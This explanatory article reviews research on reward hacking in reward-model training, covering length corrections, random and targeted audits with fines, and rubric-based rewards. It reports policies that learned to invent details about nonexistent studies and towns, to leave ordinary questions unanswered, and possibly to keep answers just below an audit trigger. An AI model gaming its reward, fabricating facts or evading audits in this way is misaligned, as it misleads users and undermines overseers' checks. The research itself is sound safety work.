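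One of the five is a length correction that Huang, Qiu and colleagues published in 2025. It estimates how scores rise with length across all answers and subtracts the trend. On a set of general requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure pools answers to different requests, while best-of-N compares answers to the same request. Within single requests, the correction left all four newer reward models favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On mathematics, it made all five reward models favour longer answers, and one model's best-of-64 accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Lamparth and Fein have a competing method, so they are not neutral judges of this one, but they also list their own among the five because of the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

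### Checking answers during training

A developer can also check some answers during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this with policies and reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They used the average of two Skywork reward models as the reference reward and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it labelled. Without checks, 41% to 66% of the rise in the learned scores had no matching rise in the reference reward.

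Two of the learned reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, had the same held-out accuracy of 79.8%, but policies trained against them developed different faults. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about nonexistent studies, laws and towns. Policies trained against the Llama-based model did so for 17% or 30% of these questions, depending on the policy, but they left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. A correction designed for one of these reward models could easily be wrong for the other.

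To add audits, Wang and colleagues picked a random share of the answers during training and replaced their learned scores with the reference reward. If the learned score had been too far above the reference, they also subtracted a fine:

reward for an audited answer = reference reward − F × (overscoring beyond the tolerance)

They set the tolerance so that only a tenth of the answers exceeded it before training. They also lowered F when audits were more frequent, which kept the average fine constant. Suppose an answer exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. With F = 50 and audits of 2% of answers, the fine is 25. With F = 5 and audits of 20%, the fine is 2.5 but applies ten times as often. The expected fine is 0.5 in both cases.

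The researchers tested this on a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen-based reward model. Two language models from another family then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Training method | Answers audited | Win rate against starting policy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 424 |
| Rare audits, large fine (F = 50) | 2% | 67.2% | 479 |
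| Medium fine (F = 20) | 5% | 70.9% | 416 |
| Frequent audits, small fine (F = 5) | 20% | 71.4% | 504 |
| Audits without a fine | 5% | 68.0% | 423 |
| Audits aimed at suspicious answers (F = 20) | 8.2% | 73.1% | 470 |
| Reference reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | 525 |
| Length penalty, no audits | 0% | 60.4% | 152 |
| Lower of two reward models' scores, no audits | 0% | 61.4% | 728 |

Among the random audits with fines, each tenfold increase in frequency raised the win rate by about 4 points. Rare audits with large fines hardly helped, probably because a few heavily fined answers dominated each training step. Frequent audits also bring more of the reference reward into training, which could explain part of their advantage. Without a fine, auditing 5% of answers added only 1.4 points, so fines matter at that rate. But Wang and colleagues did not test 20% audits without a fine, and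 most of the improvement had already appeared at 5%.

The targeted audits checked answers that the Qwen-based reward model scored much higher than the Llama-based one did. They produced the best result of any partial audit, but they checked more answers than planned because the two reward models disagreed more as training went on. Per audit, they were no more effective than random ones. The policy may also have learned to keep its answers just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell in that range, compared with 0.1% under random audits, though the difference could be due to chance.

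All the audits came from other reward models. A run like this produces about 307,000 answers, so having people audit 5% of them would take about 15,000 judgements. A large company could afford that, but hurried raters would introduce their own errors.

### Why the two common remedies did worse

The judges rated both the length penalty and the pair of reward models worse than no audit. The researchers had chosen the length penalty in trials of 150 steps, where it kept answers close to their original length of about 240 tokens. Over the full 600 steps, it shortened them to 152 tokens. The resulting policy also scored lower on the reference reward than the one trained without audits, so this looks like an overcorrection. A weaker penalty might have done better.

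The evidence against the pair of reward models is less clear. This method gave each answer the lower of the scores from the Qwen-based and Llama-based models, so an answer had to score well on both. Answers grew to 728 tokens. The same policy had also grown very wordy when trained against the Llama-based model alone (847 tokens), and combining reward models can't remove a preference they share, as Eisenstein and colleagues had found. But this policy scored slightly higher on the reference reward than the one trained without audits (1.78 against 1.67). There were only two training runs, and their win rates differed considerably. Either the judges penalized long answers too much or the reference reward penalized them too little, and the experiment doesn't show which.

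More training data was a more reliable remedy. In best-of-64 selection, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the rise in learned score had no matching rise in the reference reward. That share fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The comparison labels came from the reference reward itself, so they had none of the errors that human raters make.

### Whether readable rewards avoid the problem

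If a reward consists of named criteria with visible weights, a developer can find a fault by reading it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the constitution (a written set of principles for a model's behaviour) discouraged sycophancy, but the fitted reward still favoured it. A developer could at least see the relevant weight and change it by hand, which isn't possible when agreement is spread through a network's activations.

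Changing a weight by hand is the same kind of correction as deleting length from the score in the example above. Its effect still depends on which other features tend to occur with the weighted one in the policy's answers. If agreeable answers also tend to be clearer, removing the reward for agreement could make answers less clear. Lamparth and colleagues state their theorem for any reward that gives a single number, including rubric scores and automatic checks. A readable reward makes it easier to see how a correction changed the score, but the developer still has to test the policy.

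Written criteria can also be wrong, as with the rubrics for supportiveness and social harmony that made small models more sycophantic. Even with sound criteria, a grader that doesn't look up references will credit an invented study as readily as a hurried rater would. The policies that learned to describe nonexistent laws and towns exploited the same weakness in a learned reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) as another case of over-optimisation, alongside the learned reward models studied by Gao and colleagues.

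Automatic checks avoid this weakness where a program can verify the answer, but they don't undo habits that a policy has already learned. Wang and colleagues followed three series of open language models through training. In all three, the share of answers with headings, lists and similar formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences. That share stayed about the same in the last stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify.
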